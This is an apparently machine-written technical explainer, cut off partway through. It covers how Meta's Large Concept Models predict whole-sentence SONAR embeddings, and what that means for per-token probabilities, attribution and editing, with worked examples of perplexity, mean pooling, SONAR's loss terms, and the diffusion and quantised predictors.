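# Language models that predict whole sentence embeddings: what happens to token-level confidence, attribution and editing

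## What a token-by-token model shows, and what changes when it predicts sentences

A language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Nearly all well-known models do this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), calls next-token prediction the standard objective for training large models.

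Some research systems predict the whole next sentence as a long list of numbers, which a separate program turns into words. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) presented the best-known example, Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM), as a proof of concept. People who check, debug or steer language models rely on numbers that exist at every token. An LCM has no such per-token numbers at the stage that determines the content of the next sentence, although it does have some at a later stage.

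### Tokens, logits and likelihood

Suppose a text begins "Anna checked the timetable." and continues "The train leaves at noon." Counting the full stop, the second sentence has six tokens. At each position a token model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has around 100,000 entries. The softmax function then makes probabilities of the logits:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

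Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the model gives "six" a probability of 0.30 and "noon" 0.05 after "The train leaves at", the logit of "six" is higher by ln 6, or about 1.8.

With invented numbers, the whole sentence might look like this:

| Token | Probability, given everything before it |
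|---|---|
| The | 0.40 |
| train | 0.50 |
| leaves | 0.25 |
| at | 0.80 |
| noon | 0.05 |
| . | 0.90 |

The product of the six numbers is 0.0018. That is the likelihood of the sentence: the probability that the model assigns to exactly this text in this place. Likelihoods shrink as texts get longer, so researchers usually report perplexity, which corrects for length:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)^{-1/T}$$

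The perplexity of the six tokens above is about 2.9, which means the model was roughly as uncertain on average as if it were choosing evenly among 2.9 tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and a single surprising word can raise it a lot. If the model had given "noon" a probability of 0.50, the perplexity would have been just under 2.

The calculation follows the true text. At the fifth position, "six" was six times as probable as "noon", so a model writing freely would have produced "six" more often. To score the sentence, we still feed in "noon" and then look up the probability of the full stop. This is called teacher forcing, and developers train token models the same way, on the true preceding text instead of the model's own output.

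### Reading, tracing and changing a word

The simplest use of these probabilities is to find possible errors in a text. In the example, "noon" has a probability of only 0.05, so someone looking for errors would check it first. Researchers also use the probabilities to see what a change in training will do. *Conceptizer* (2026), which adds a concept-level training loss to a token model, lists the probabilities at one position of a running example before the first training step. Tokens that belong to none of its concepts, including the word pieces "-related" and "-safe", together have 20.9% of the probability, and the new loss will lower all their logits.

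An observer can also trace an output word back to parts of the input. One method is to change an input word and run the model again. If replacing "timetable" with "photograph" lowers the probability of "noon" from 0.05 to 0.01, then "timetable" contributed to that probability. Another is to compute a gradient, which measures how fast the logit of "noon" changes when the internal representation of each input token shifts slightly. Both methods need a number for the output word, such as its probability or logit.

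Finally, one can change the model's output directly. Setting the logit of "noon" to minus infinity before the softmax makes its probability exactly zero and raises the probabilities of the other tokens proportionally ("six" goes from 0.30 to about 0.32). Software that forces a model to produce valid code or a fixed format uses this method at each step to rule out tokens that would break the format. One can also replace "noon" with "six" and let the model continue from there. Because the model works from left to right, the words before the change keep their probabilities, and everything after it depends on the new word.

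All of this gives access to the model's output distribution over words, but it doesn't explain the model. The model might put another 0.04 on "twelve" and 0.02 on "midday", so 0.05 understates the probability it gives to a midday departure, and the figures in the table don't show whether the train really leaves then. Tracing can similarly show that an input word affected an output word, but not how the effect passed through the network. Still, these are the tools people have, and they all need a probability or a logit for a particular word at a particular place.

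### The same text as a row of vectors

A sentence embedding, or sentence vector, is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a sentence of any length. An encoder produces the list, and a good encoder produces similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The Large Concept Model (LCM) uses SONAR, a multilingual encoder and decoder that Meta published in 2023. Each SONAR vector has 1,024 numbers.

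*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) mixes the vectors of two sentences, "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library", and decodes the results with the SONAR decoder. A quarter of the way from the first to the second, the decoder still wrote the first sentence. Halfway, it wrote "I like to walk in the park", and at three quarters the setting had changed to the library. Another pair set a terrible restaurant with slow service against an excellent one with prompt service, and the midpoint decoded as excellent food with slow service. A sentence vector also has no separate slot for a word that anyone could look up or protect. Even before any mixing, the decoder changed "The food at this restaurant" to "The food in this restaurant", keeping the meaning but not the exact wording.

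To generate text with the LCM, a program first splits the input into sentences, and the SONAR encoder turns each sentence into one vector, which Meta calls a concept. The LCM itself takes the sequence of vectors so far and predicts a vector for the next sentence. The SONAR decoder then writes that sentence token by token. The predicted vector can also go directly back into the sequence as context for the next prediction, without first being decoded into words.

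Meta trained the predictor and kept SONAR's encoder and decoder frozen (unchanged from their release), except that it adjusted the decoder for one of the predictor's several variants.

The sentence predictor doesn't produce a probability like the 0.05. Softmax requires a sum over every candidate, which a computer can do for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But that vocabulary allows 10<sup>50</sup> ten-token strings, nearly all of them gibberish, and no computer can sum over that many. The predictor therefore outputs a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, without a list of rival sentences and their probabilities. Barrault and colleagues write that their models "cannot produce the probability explicitly", so they replace perplexity with other measures, such as the distance between the predicted vector and the true one.

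The decoder, on the other hand, is an ordinary token model with a vocabulary, logits and a softmax. When it writes "noon", it does so with some probability, say 0.97. But it computes that probability from the vector it received and the words it has already written in that sentence. It never had Anna or the timetable as input. A figure of 0.97 might mean only that the vector clearly encodes "noon", even if the prediction of the vector was very uncertain. Any account of such a system therefore has to explain where in the pipeline token-level information still exists and what it describes there.

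### Meta's reasons

Barrault and colleagues start from the example of a speaker who gives the same fifteen-minute talk several times. The words change each time, and perhaps even the language, but the order of the ideas stays the same. They argue that a model with an explicit level above the word should write more coherent long texts than one that has to learn that structure implicitly.

Their own small-scale comparison doesn't support this. They trained a token model of 1.4 billion parameters on the same data as their 1.6-billion-parameter LCMs and had all of them write stories. On an automatic coherence score from 0 to 1, the token model got 0.984 and the two best LCMs got 0.968 and 0.938. Perhaps planning doesn't help much with short stories. In a later experiment, they trained an LCM to predict a brief plan of what should come next along with its sentences. A language model judge rated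 its coherence at 2.82 out of 5, against 2.74 for an LCM without plans. The difference is statistically significant but small, and since both models predict sentences, it doesn't show how either compares with a token model.

The case for independence from language is stronger. SONAR covers 200 languages in text, and the predictor handles only vectors, so in principle it can work in any of them, whatever language it learned from. Barrault and colleagues tested this on news summaries in 42 languages, using an LCM of 7 billion parameters that had seen only English. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Over the six languages that both models officially support, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, a token model from Meta, averaged 19.7. The LCM's lead came from English, where it scored 23.5 to Llama's 20.7. On the other five languages, both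 models averaged about 19.5, which is a respectable result for the LCM because only Llama had trained on those languages.

Predicting sentences also shortens the sequences the model processes. In a standard transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, the computation needed to relate every position to every other grows with the square of the number of positions. Barrault and colleagues assume 10 to 20 tokens per sentence and conclude that the LCM's sequences are at least ten times shorter. This estimate appears cautious, since the Gutenberg books in their test set have a median of 15,204 tokens and a median of 457 sentences, a ratio of about 33. At that ratio, the number of pairs of positions would fall roughly a thousandfold. The saving applies only to the predictor, because the decoder still has to write every token.

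They also expect the design to make local edits easier for users. This seems inconsistent with the loss of control over single words, unless they mean edits to whole sentences.

### Research models, as of 2026

These systems still seem to be confined to research. Barrault and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "still a long path" to the performance of flagship models, and that getting there would take, among other things, more than 70 billion parameters. Their largest LCM has 7 billion. Meta has continued this work. In *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (ICLR 2026), Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk extended the LCM to images and video, keeping the prediction of the next vector as its training objective. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) introduced a successor to the embedding space and a model called Spectrum, which reads earlier sentences as vectors but, unlike the LCM,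 learns from the probabilities of output tokens.

Other groups have also kept the tokens. The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters. The team calls it the largest demonstration so far of a latent-space language model, meaning one that predicts in a space of internal vectors rather than words. The model predicts concepts that span several tokens, but uses them to guide ordinary token-by-token output. *Next-Concept Modeling* (Kumbong, Khare and colleagues, 2026) describes models of about 100 million parameters that predict a text as layers of codes, from coarse to fine.

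Kumbong and colleagues mention two commercial systems, Mercury and DiffusionGemma, that don't write strictly word by word. Both are diffusion models that fill in many tokens in parallel over several passes, but they predict tokens, not sentence vectors. Verdict's *Meta launches Muse Spark as first model from Superintelligence Labs* describes Muse Spark, which runs Meta's own assistant, as a large language model, but that description doesn't specify its architecture. No company appears to have announced a product built on an LCM, though a company could be running one without announcing it.

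## Turning a sentence into one vector and back

SONAR often changes a few words when it encodes and decodes a sentence, as it did with the restaurant sentence earlier. An LCM's wording can therefore differ slightly from the original text even when it predicts the next vector perfectly. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, tested a version that reproduced wording almost exactly. They settled for less exact wording because that version was much worse at matching sentences across languages.

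### The encoder, the vector and the decoder

Duquenne and colleagues started from NLLB 1B, a Meta translation model for 200 languages. Its encoder reads the source sentence and its decoder writes the translation, each using 24 transformer layers. The encoder produces a list of numbers for every token. Each list also depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". In an ordinary translation model, the decoder can use all these lists at every step, so when translating "noon" it can draw mostly on the list for that word.

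SONAR's decoder has no such access. After the last encoder layer, SONAR averages the lists into a single vector, which researchers call mean pooling:

$$v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $h_t$ is the encoder's list of 1,024 numbers for token $t$. Averaging reduces a six-token sentence from 6,144 numbers to 1,024, and a sixty-token sentence from 61,440 to 1,024. The average doesn't record what each token contributed, so it is harder to trace words later.

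Duquenne and colleagues considered two other ways to get one vector. Taking the largest value at each of the 1,024 positions gave worse results in early tests, because it produced a different range of values from the one NLLB was trained with. Using only the encoder's output for the end-of-sentence token made training unstable.

The decoder then writes the sentence from $v$ and the words it has already written:

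$$P(y \mid v) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v)$$

The user chooses the output language. The decoder uses beam search with five beams by default, according to *SPARTA* (2025), which uses SONAR to generate paraphrases. At each step, it keeps the five most probable partial sentences, and it returns the best complete sentence it finds. The user therefore sees one wording, even if the decoder gave others nearly the same probability.

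### What each part of the training loss does

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower a single number, the loss. SONAR's loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAE}}$$

The first term is for machine translation. The encoder turns a sentence in one language into a vector $v$, and the loss is $-\log P(y \mid v)$, where $y$ is the true translation. Giving translations similar vectors can lower this loss. If the French and Swahili versions of a sentence have almost the same vector, the decoder only has to learn one way of writing the English from it. But the term doesn't require similar vectors, because a deep decoder like SONAR's can also learn to write the same English sentence from two distant vectors. LASER, an earlier sentence encoder, used a shallow decoder to make this less likely.

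The second term deals with this directly. It is the mean squared error (MSE), here the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. With this term alone, the encoder could reduce every distance to zero by giving every sentence in every language the same vector, which would be useless. The translation term prevents this because a decoder can't write different sentences from identical vectors.

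The third term, denoising auto-encoding, is the only one that directly rewards reproducing the exact wording. The encoder reads a damaged version of a sentence, and the decoder has to write the original in the same language. Training uses damaged input because plain copying is so easy to learn that the model would learn it at the expense of translation. Translation alone does less to make the model preserve wording. "Chair" and "chairman" can both become "président" in French, so a model can translate a sentence containing either word correctly without encoding which one was used.

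The translation and denoising terms are both sums of token log-probabilities, so the weight of 0.01 on denoising means that a translation error counts a hundred times as much as an equally large denoising error. The weight on the distance term is harder to interpret because squared distances are on a different scale.

### Exact wording against matching across languages

Duquenne and colleagues trained several versions with different losses and tested each on FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. To measure reconstruction, they encoded a sentence, decoded it in the same language and compared the result with the original using spBLEU. BLEU scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference text. spBLEU counts word pieces from a shared multilingual vocabulary instead of words.

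Their matching test, xsim, takes each non-English sentence and finds the English sentence whose vector is closest to it in direction, as measured by cosine similarity. If that sentence isn't the true translation, it counts as an error. This is fairly easy when the other sentences are about different things, so a harder version, xsim++, adds copies of the true translations with a number, name or causal relation changed. For a sentence about two trains to Lyon, the candidates might include one about six trains to Lyon and another about two trains to Turin.

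| Training loss | Translation into English (spBLEU) | Reconstruction (spBLEU) | xsim error | xsim++ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 33.2 | 28.6 | 1.3% | 19.6% |
| Translation + full auto-encoding | 17.6 | 94.6 | 15.9% | 65.7% |
| Translation + 0.1 denoising | 31.6 | 41.6 | 2.6% | 26.2% |
| Translation + 0.1 MSE | 31.7 | 27.2 | 1.3% | 14.3% |
| SONAR (all three terms) | 32.9 | 32.4 | 1.4% | 15.2% |
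| SONAR with fine-tuned decoder | 32.7 | 41.7 | 1.4% | 15.2% |

The model in the second row was trained to reproduce undamaged sentences, with this task weighted equally with translation. Its reconstruction score of 94.6 shows that 1,024 numbers can hold nearly the exact text of a typical sentence, so SONAR doesn't lose wording because its vectors are too small. But the xsim++ error rose to 65.7% because the encoder had learned separate representations for different languages. An LCM built on these vectors would probably lose its main advantage, since a predictor trained on English would receive unfamiliar vectors for every other language.

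xsim++ measures whether a changed detail moves the vector further than a change of language does, so an error doesn't mean that the number or name is missing from the vector. The auto-encoding version made the most errors on this test, but its decoder could reproduce almost every sentence. Distances between vectors matter for an LCM because its simplest version learns by reducing the distance to the true next vector. If the vectors for "six trains" and "two trains" are very close together, the predictor is penalized little for confusing them.

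SONAR's error was 15.2%, far below that of the best earlier encoders, LaBSE (36.1%) and LASER3 (36.4%). Without the altered copies, it was only 1.4%, so about nine in ten of SONAR's errors come from near-identical sentences. Some errors also come from languages with little training data. SONAR's error was 9.3% on the 98 languages that all three encoders support and 4.8% for French.

The last two rows of the table use the same vectors. For the last row, Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder for another 50,000 steps. For each pair of translations, they picked a random point between the two vectors and trained the decoder to write the target sentence from it. Reconstruction rose by 9.3 points, so the first decoder had evidently left information in the vectors unused.

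Duquenne and colleagues warn that a decoder's internal language modelling may restore information that the vector doesn't contain. For example, nearly any language model would write "Scotia" after "Halifax, Nova". A reconstruction score therefore reflects both the vector and the decoder, which makes it hard to say exactly how much of the sentence the vector holds.

The scores in the table are averages over 200 languages, and English scores much higher. Barrault and colleagues measured BLEU on English text only, and SONAR's standard decoder scored 79.5 on FLORES sentences and 70.5 on books from Project Gutenberg. They also trained a new English decoder on vectors with added noise, and it scored 88.0 and 85.6 with the same encoder. So the vectors hold more of the wording than the standard decoder reproduces, at least for English.

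### One sentence, encoded and decoded

Duquenne and colleagues give an example of what such scores look like in practice. They encoded a 36-word English sentence about Dr. Ehud Ur, a professor of medicine in Halifax, Nova Scotia. It names his university and the diabetes association where he chairs a division, and it reports his view that some research is at an early point. All the names came back correctly, and three words changed:

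| Original | After encoding and decoding |
|---|---|
| chair | chairman |
| cautioned | warned |
| early days | early stages |

We can work out the BLEU score by hand. Ignoring punctuation, 33 of the 36 words match, along with 30 of the 35 pairs of neighbouring words, 27 of the 34 sequences of three and 24 of the 33 sequences of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four fractions, and since both sentences have the same length, there is no penalty for being too short:

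$$100 \times \left(\frac{33}{36}\cdot\frac{30}{35}\cdot\frac{27}{34}\cdot\frac{24}{33}\right)^{1/4} \approx 82$$

This is close to the English average of 79.5. A typical English sentence may therefore lose about one word in twelve, although the same average could also come from many perfect copies and a few bad failures.

The example keeps nearly the same meaning, but "chairman" suggests a man where "chair" doesn't, and "warned" is a little stronger than "cautioned". Most readers of a summary wouldn't mind these changes, but someone checking a quotation or a contract would. BLEU doesn't distinguish small changes in meaning from large ones, because it gives every word the same weight. If SONAR had turned "chair" into "treasurer", the score would have been the same.

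Speech recognition shows a similar pattern. SONAR also has encoders that turn speech into vectors in the same space, and Duquenne and colleagues used them to transcribe recordings. On French, SONAR got a BLEU score of 64.1, well below the 82.0 of Whisper v2, OpenAI's dedicated speech recogniser. On BERTScore, which compares meaning more than exact words, the two were closer, with 0.939 for SONAR and 0.969 for Whisper. Duquenne and colleagues attribute much of the BLEU gap to paraphrasing. This seems plausible, but BERTScores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, which makes any gap look small.

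*ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) instead counted how often SONAR's decoder returned an exact copy of an encoded passage. On passages from 500 English Wikipedia articles, it did so for 14.6% of passages of 8 tokens, 6.6% at 16 tokens, 0.8% at 32 and none at 64. These rates are probably lower than they would be in an LCM, because SONAR was trained on whole sentences and many of Li's fixed-length passages must begin or end mid-sentence. The BLEU scores were much better than the exact-copy rates suggest, at 70.3 for 8 tokens and 66.8 for 32, so the decoder usually returned most of the words even though it rarely returned all of them.

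An LCM's output text alone can't show where a choice between near-synonyms came from. If the output contains "chairman", the predicted vector may have been exactly the one that SONAR produces for a sentence with "chair".

### Where one vector ends and the next begins

Splitting a document into sentences is hard because web text often has missing punctuation, odd formatting and very long sentences. Barrault and colleagues compared SpaCy, which splits text by rules, with Segment any Text (SaT), a model that estimates the probability that a sentence ends at each token. SaT relies less on punctuation and capital letters, but its results depend on a threshold that the user sets.

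They also made a version of each that caps sentences at 200 characters. The capped SpaCy breaks up longer sentences using punctuation marks, and the capped SaT cuts them at the next most probable boundary.

To compare the four, Barrault and colleagues split 10,000 documents into about 500,000 sentences, encoded and decoded every piece, and computed BLEU against the original. Both uncapped versions did clearly worse at every length, especially above 250 characters. The capped SaT was slightly but consistently better than the capped SpaCy, so they used it to prepare the LCM's training data. The test shows which pieces SONAR can reproduce, but not whether these pieces, which Meta calls concepts, are sensible units of thought.

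The sentence about Dr. Ur has 225 characters, so this splitter would cut it in two. If it cut before "cautioned", the second piece would have no subject, and the LCM would treat it as a separate concept. Barrault and colleagues note that a badly placed cut can produce pieces that are shorter but more sensitive to noise.

The splitter also determines the smallest unit a researcher can inspect in the predictor's output. The predictor produces one vector per piece, so a researcher can measure its distance from the true vector or replace it. A 200-character piece can contain more than 30 English words.

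Smaller pieces would allow closer inspection, but very short ones would remove one of the main reasons for predicting whole sentences, which is to save computation. Barrault and colleagues estimate that an LCM needs more computation than an ordinary token model when sentences have 10 tokens or fewer, counting the encoding and decoding.

### Newer embedding spaces

Meta's successor to SONAR, OmniSONAR, also uses 1,024 numbers per sentence. *Omnilingual SONAR* describes an encoder that starts from Llama 3.2 1B, a small token model. OmniSONAR adds a special token to the beginning of each sentence and uses the encoder's output for that token as the sentence vector, without averaging.

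The main change is in the training loss. OmniSONAR keeps the translation term but replaces the squared distance with a contrastive loss, which rewards the encoder for placing a sentence closer to its true translation than to other sentences. In a later stage, these other sentences include altered copies that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for the purpose. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", the copies include a negated version and one with 12 units. The part of the loss that deals with them is:

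$$-\log \frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{e^{s(x,y)} + \sum_{j} e^{s(x,h_j)}}$$

Here $x$ is the sentence, $y$ is its translation, $h_j$ are the altered copies and $s$ is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. The fraction is a softmax over a handful of sentences, which is easy to compute. Suppose the true translation has a cosine similarity of 0.90 and five altered copies have 0.88. The fraction is then $1/(1 + 5e^{-2})$, or about 0.60. If training pushes the copies down to 0.85, the fraction rises to about 0.97. The loss stays high unless changing a number in the sentence moves its vector noticeably.

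This seems to have worked. Over roughly 200 languages, OmniSONAR's xsim++ error was 6.1%, against 15.3% for SONAR. OmniSONAR was trained on much the same kind of altered sentences that xsim++ uses, but a set of shorter training runs suggests that this explains only a small part of the improvement. In those runs, the error was 16.2% with the contrastive loss alone. Adding the decoder's translation loss, which requires the vector to support a translation token by token, accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the error to 9.0%. Adding the altered copies cut it further to 7.1%.

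*Omnilingual SONAR* reports a reconstruction score for whole documents. The team encoded 100 English how-to articles, averaging 6,725 characters, as sequences of sentence vectors and trained a version of Spectrum to reconstruct the full text. It got a BLEU score of 99.71, so almost nothing was lost. This isn't comparable with SONAR's 79.5, because Spectrum is a much larger model and reads all of a document's vectors together, while an LCM's decoder gets one vector at a time. If a name appears in five sentences, Spectrum can use all five vectors to recover it.

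Translation is a better test of what a single OmniSONAR vector contains. On FLORES, the decoder translated sentences into English from one vector each and scored 55.4 on chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation. SONAR scored 52.9, and NLLB-3B, a larger translation model with access to every source token, scored 55.8. One vector is apparently enough to translate a sentence almost as well as NLLB-3B does. But a good translation can use different words from the reference, so these scores are better evidence that the vector preserves meaning than that it preserves wording.

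Li instead trained an encoder and decoder only to reproduce text. His system reproduced 70.0% of 8-token passages exactly, against 14.6% for SONAR, whose vectors are the same size. At 32 tokens, his system reproduced only 2.2% exactly, and SONAR had the higher BLEU score, 66.8 to 56.3. SONAR also did better on all four of his tests of whether similar texts have similar vectors. Duquenne and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2023 in a quite different system.

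Li has another way to split text into pieces. His decoder writes backwards from the last token, its predictions are compared with the real text, and the piece ends after one mistake or a set number of them. Difficult passages get shorter pieces, and the average length can range from 6.5 to 12.2 tokens without retraining. A splitter like this would fit the pieces to what the decoder can reproduce, whereas the 200-character cap applies the same limit to easy and difficult text. But the pieces are so short that an LCM would lose much of its saving in computation.

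Li trained separate models to read the vectors directly, without his decoder. They could reliably identify the topic of a text but struggled to extract exact details. A predictor that takes such a vector as input may therefore fail to find a name or number that the vector's own decoder writes back correctly.

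## Predicting the next sentence vector

SONAR encodes each sentence as one vector, but many different sentences could come next in a text. After "Anna checked the timetable.", the next sentence might give the departure time, report a cancellation or have Anna run for the platform. A token model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The LCM's predictor has to do something comparable with vectors, and in December 2024 Barrault and colleagues published a comparison of five versions. Base-LCM outputs one fixed vector for a given text. One-Tower and Two-Tower use diffusion to sample a vector, and two versions of Quant-LCM build one from a fixed set of smaller vectors.

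### Base-LCM and the average of all continuations

Base-LCM is a 32-layer transformer of the usual design, with vectors in place of tokens at both ends. An input layer rescales each SONAR vector, using the median and spread of each of its 1,024 numbers over a sample of texts, and expands it to the 2,048 numbers that the network works with. An output layer reverses both steps. During training, the network reads the true preceding vectors and learns to reduce the squared distance between its prediction and the true next vector:

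$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Base}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_n \lVert f(x_{<n}) - x_n\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_n$ is the vector of sentence $n$, $f(x_{<n})$ is the prediction from all the sentences before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training documents.

This loss is a problem when a text could continue in more than one way. Suppose sentence vectors had only two numbers and Anna's story had two equally likely continuations, "The train leaves at noon." at (2, 0) and "Every train was cancelled." at (0, 2). If the model predicts (2, 0), the squared distance is 0 half the time and 8 the other half, so the average loss is 4. Predicting (0, 2) gives the same average loss. But if the model predicts (1, 1), the squared distance is 2 either way. Training therefore pushes the model towards (1, 1), even though neither continuation has that vector.

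The same happens with any number of continuations and dimensions. If $a$ is the prediction and $\mu$ is the average of the possible next vectors, weighted by how likely each one is, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - a\rVert^2 = \lVert a - \mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2$$

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the loss is lowest when $a = \mu$. A larger model or more data wouldn't solve the problem, because a perfect Base-LCM would output this average.

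The harm from averaging depends on which sentence, if any, lies near the average. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, the midpoint of the two restaurant reviews decoded to a fluent sentence, but it described a meal that neither review mentioned. When there are many different continuations, the average may not be close to any sentence.

The single point also doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. A Base-LCM that outputs (1, 1) may have given equal weight to noon and a cancellation, or nearly all the weight to a third sentence whose vector is (1, 1). A token model's softmax would show two tokens at 0.5 in the first case and one token near 1 in the second. Base-LCM outputs the same vector in both cases, and rerunning it on the same text doesn't change that vector.

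### Drawing a vector by diffusion

Barrault and colleagues took their main alternative from image generation, where many different pictures can fit one caption. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, it receives a mixture of the true next vector $x^0$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x^t = \alpha_t x^0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0 (the clean vector) to 1 (pure noise), divided into 100 steps, and $\alpha_t^2$ is the share of signal in the mixture. From the noisy vector and the preceding sentences, the model has to guess the clean vector, with this loss:

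$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x^0 - \mu_\theta(x^t, t, x_{<n})\rVert^2$$

The loss is squared error again, so the best guess is still an average, but only over the sentences that could plausibly have produced this noisy vector. Pure noise doesn't rule out any sentence, so the best guess is the same as Base-LCM's. When little noise is left, usually only one sentence could have produced the vector.

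To generate a sentence vector, the program starts from random noise and alternates between guessing the clean vector and removing some of the noise. We can follow this for Anna's two continuations, with an ideal model and only three steps. Each new noisy vector combines the latest guess with the noise which that guess implies, in new proportions:

| Share of signal | Noisy vector | Best guess of the clean vector |
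|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.5, 0.2) | (1.1, 0.9) |
| 50% | (0.9, 0.6) | (1.4, 0.6) |
| 90% | (1.3, 0.6) | (2.0, 0.0) |

The first guess is close to the average, (1, 1). But the starting noise was slightly closer to the noon sentence, and every step moved the guess further towards that sentence until it reached (2, 0). If the start had been (0.2, 0.5), the same steps would have led to the cancellation sentence. Over many runs, an ideal model would reach each sentence about half the time.

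The two diffusion LCMs differ in how they process the context. One-Tower is a single 32-layer transformer that processes the clean preceding vectors and the noisy one together. Two-Tower has a 5-layer network that processes the preceding sentences and a 13-layer network that uses the first network's output to remove the noise. That output doesn't depend on the noise level, so the first network has to run only once per sentence. Both models train with 100 noise levels but generate in 40 steps to save time.

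A technique called classifier-free guidance strengthens the influence of the context. In about 15% of training cases, Barrault and colleagues hid the preceding sentences, so that the model also learned which vectors are common in general. At generation time, the program combines the two kinds of prediction:

$$\nabla_x \log p_\gamma(x \mid y) = (1-\gamma)\,\nabla_x \log p(x) + \gamma\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$$

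$y$ is the context, and each gradient $\nabla_x \log p$ is the direction in which the vector $x$ would become more probable. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction from context. Barrault and colleagues used $\gamma = 3$ by default, which exaggerates the effect of the context. If two sentences are equally common in general and the context makes one twice as likely as the other, $\gamma = 3$ raises that ratio to roughly $2^3$, or 8 to 1. The figure is approximate because the program applies guidance separately at every noise level.

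They also started from noise at 0.6 of the scale used in training, because mutual information, a measure of how well each sentence fits the preceding text, was highest between 0.5 and 0.7. Stronger guidance also improved the fit, but it made the model repeat the context more and moved its predictions further from the true next vector. The code in *Model Card for Mimir-1.6B*, which describes another Two-Tower model, uses the same 40 steps and noise scale but guidance of 1.5, which would raise the ratio of 2 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1.

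With a diffusion LCM, someone can therefore draw a hundred vectors for the same text, decode them and count how often the train is cancelled. This recovers some of the information that Base-LCM doesn't provide. But the model doesn't assign a probability to any vector it draws, and the counts depend on settings that the developers chose to improve the text.

### Building a vector from codes

Quant-LCM replaces the continuous space with a very large but finite set of points. Barrault and colleagues tried this because sentences are discrete, so their vectors are separate points even in a continuous space. They also wanted to control randomness with the usual methods from token models, such as top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most probable options.

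The method, residual vector quantisation, approximates a vector in rounds, each with its own codebook (a fixed list of vectors). To encode (1.9, 0.3), the program might find that (2, 0) is the nearest entry in the first codebook, which leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.3). The second codebook has finer entries, and the nearest to that remainder might be (0, 0.3). The sum, (2, 0.3), is already close to the original. Barrault and colleagues built 64 codebooks of 8,192 entries each from 15 million English sentences. Choosing one entry from each codebook gives about 10<sup>250</sup> possible combinations.

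Even with all 64 codebooks, quantisation is coarse enough that SONAR's decoder reached only about 70% of the auto-encoding (reconstruction) BLEU that it gets from the original vectors. Barrault and colleagues recovered part of the loss by training the decoder further on quantised vectors. Quant-LCM-d, the version that predicts discrete codes, uses this adjusted decoder.

Quant-LCM-d predicts the entries one after another with a softmax over 8,192 options, much as a token model predicts tokens. Its probabilities multiply in the same way:

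$$p(k_1,\dots,k_{64} \mid x_{<n}) = \prod_{j=1}^{64} p(k_j \mid k_{<j}, x_{<n})$$

Here $k_j$ is the entry chosen from codebook $j$. Of the five versions, this comes closest to a token model's probabilities, and one could compute a perplexity over codes from it. But the codes don't correspond to words. Changing "noon" to "midnight" moves the vector and may change any number of the 64 codes, so a probability of 0.05 for the seventeenth code doesn't identify which word is doubtful.

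The other version, Quant-LCM-c, predicts a continuous vector with squared error. The program then looks at the remainder that the chosen entries haven't yet covered and picks an entry close to it. It can take the closest entry or draw one at random:

$$p(c_i \mid \hat r) = \frac{e^{-\beta \lVert c_i - \hat r\rVert}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta \lVert c_k - \hat r\rVert}}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted remainder and the $c_i$ are the entries of the current codebook. The formula has the form of a softmax, and its probabilities follow from the distances and from $\beta$, which the user sets. The model doesn't learn them. If one entry is 0.10 away and another 0.12, the closer one is 1.2 times as probable with $\beta = 10$ and 55 times as probable with $\beta = 200$. The model's uncertainty about the next sentence affects these probabilities only through the predicted point.

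Squared error also pulls Quant-LCM-c towards the average, but each entry the model picks narrows the range of sentences that the next prediction averages over. For tests on single sentences, Barrault and colleagues set $k$ to 1, so both versions always took their best option and, like Base-LCM, gave only one answer per context.

The Intern-NCP Team returned to codebooks in 2026 for concepts that span a few tokens. According to *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, direct regression would let a model produce arbitrary vectors. The team's model therefore divides each concept vector into segments, predicts probabilities over the codebook entries for each segment, and mixes the entries in those proportions. The mixture must lie between the entries, which rules out extreme vectors. But the team trains the model with squared error, so the best mixture is still the average of the possible next vectors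 wherever the codebook can express it. The probabilities are mixing weights and needn't match how likely each concept is.

### Five substitutes for perplexity

Barrault and colleagues tested their models with teacher forcing, as in a perplexity calculation, but instead of perplexity they used five other measures to evaluate the predicted vector $\hat x_n$ and the sentence $\hat s_n$ decoded from it.

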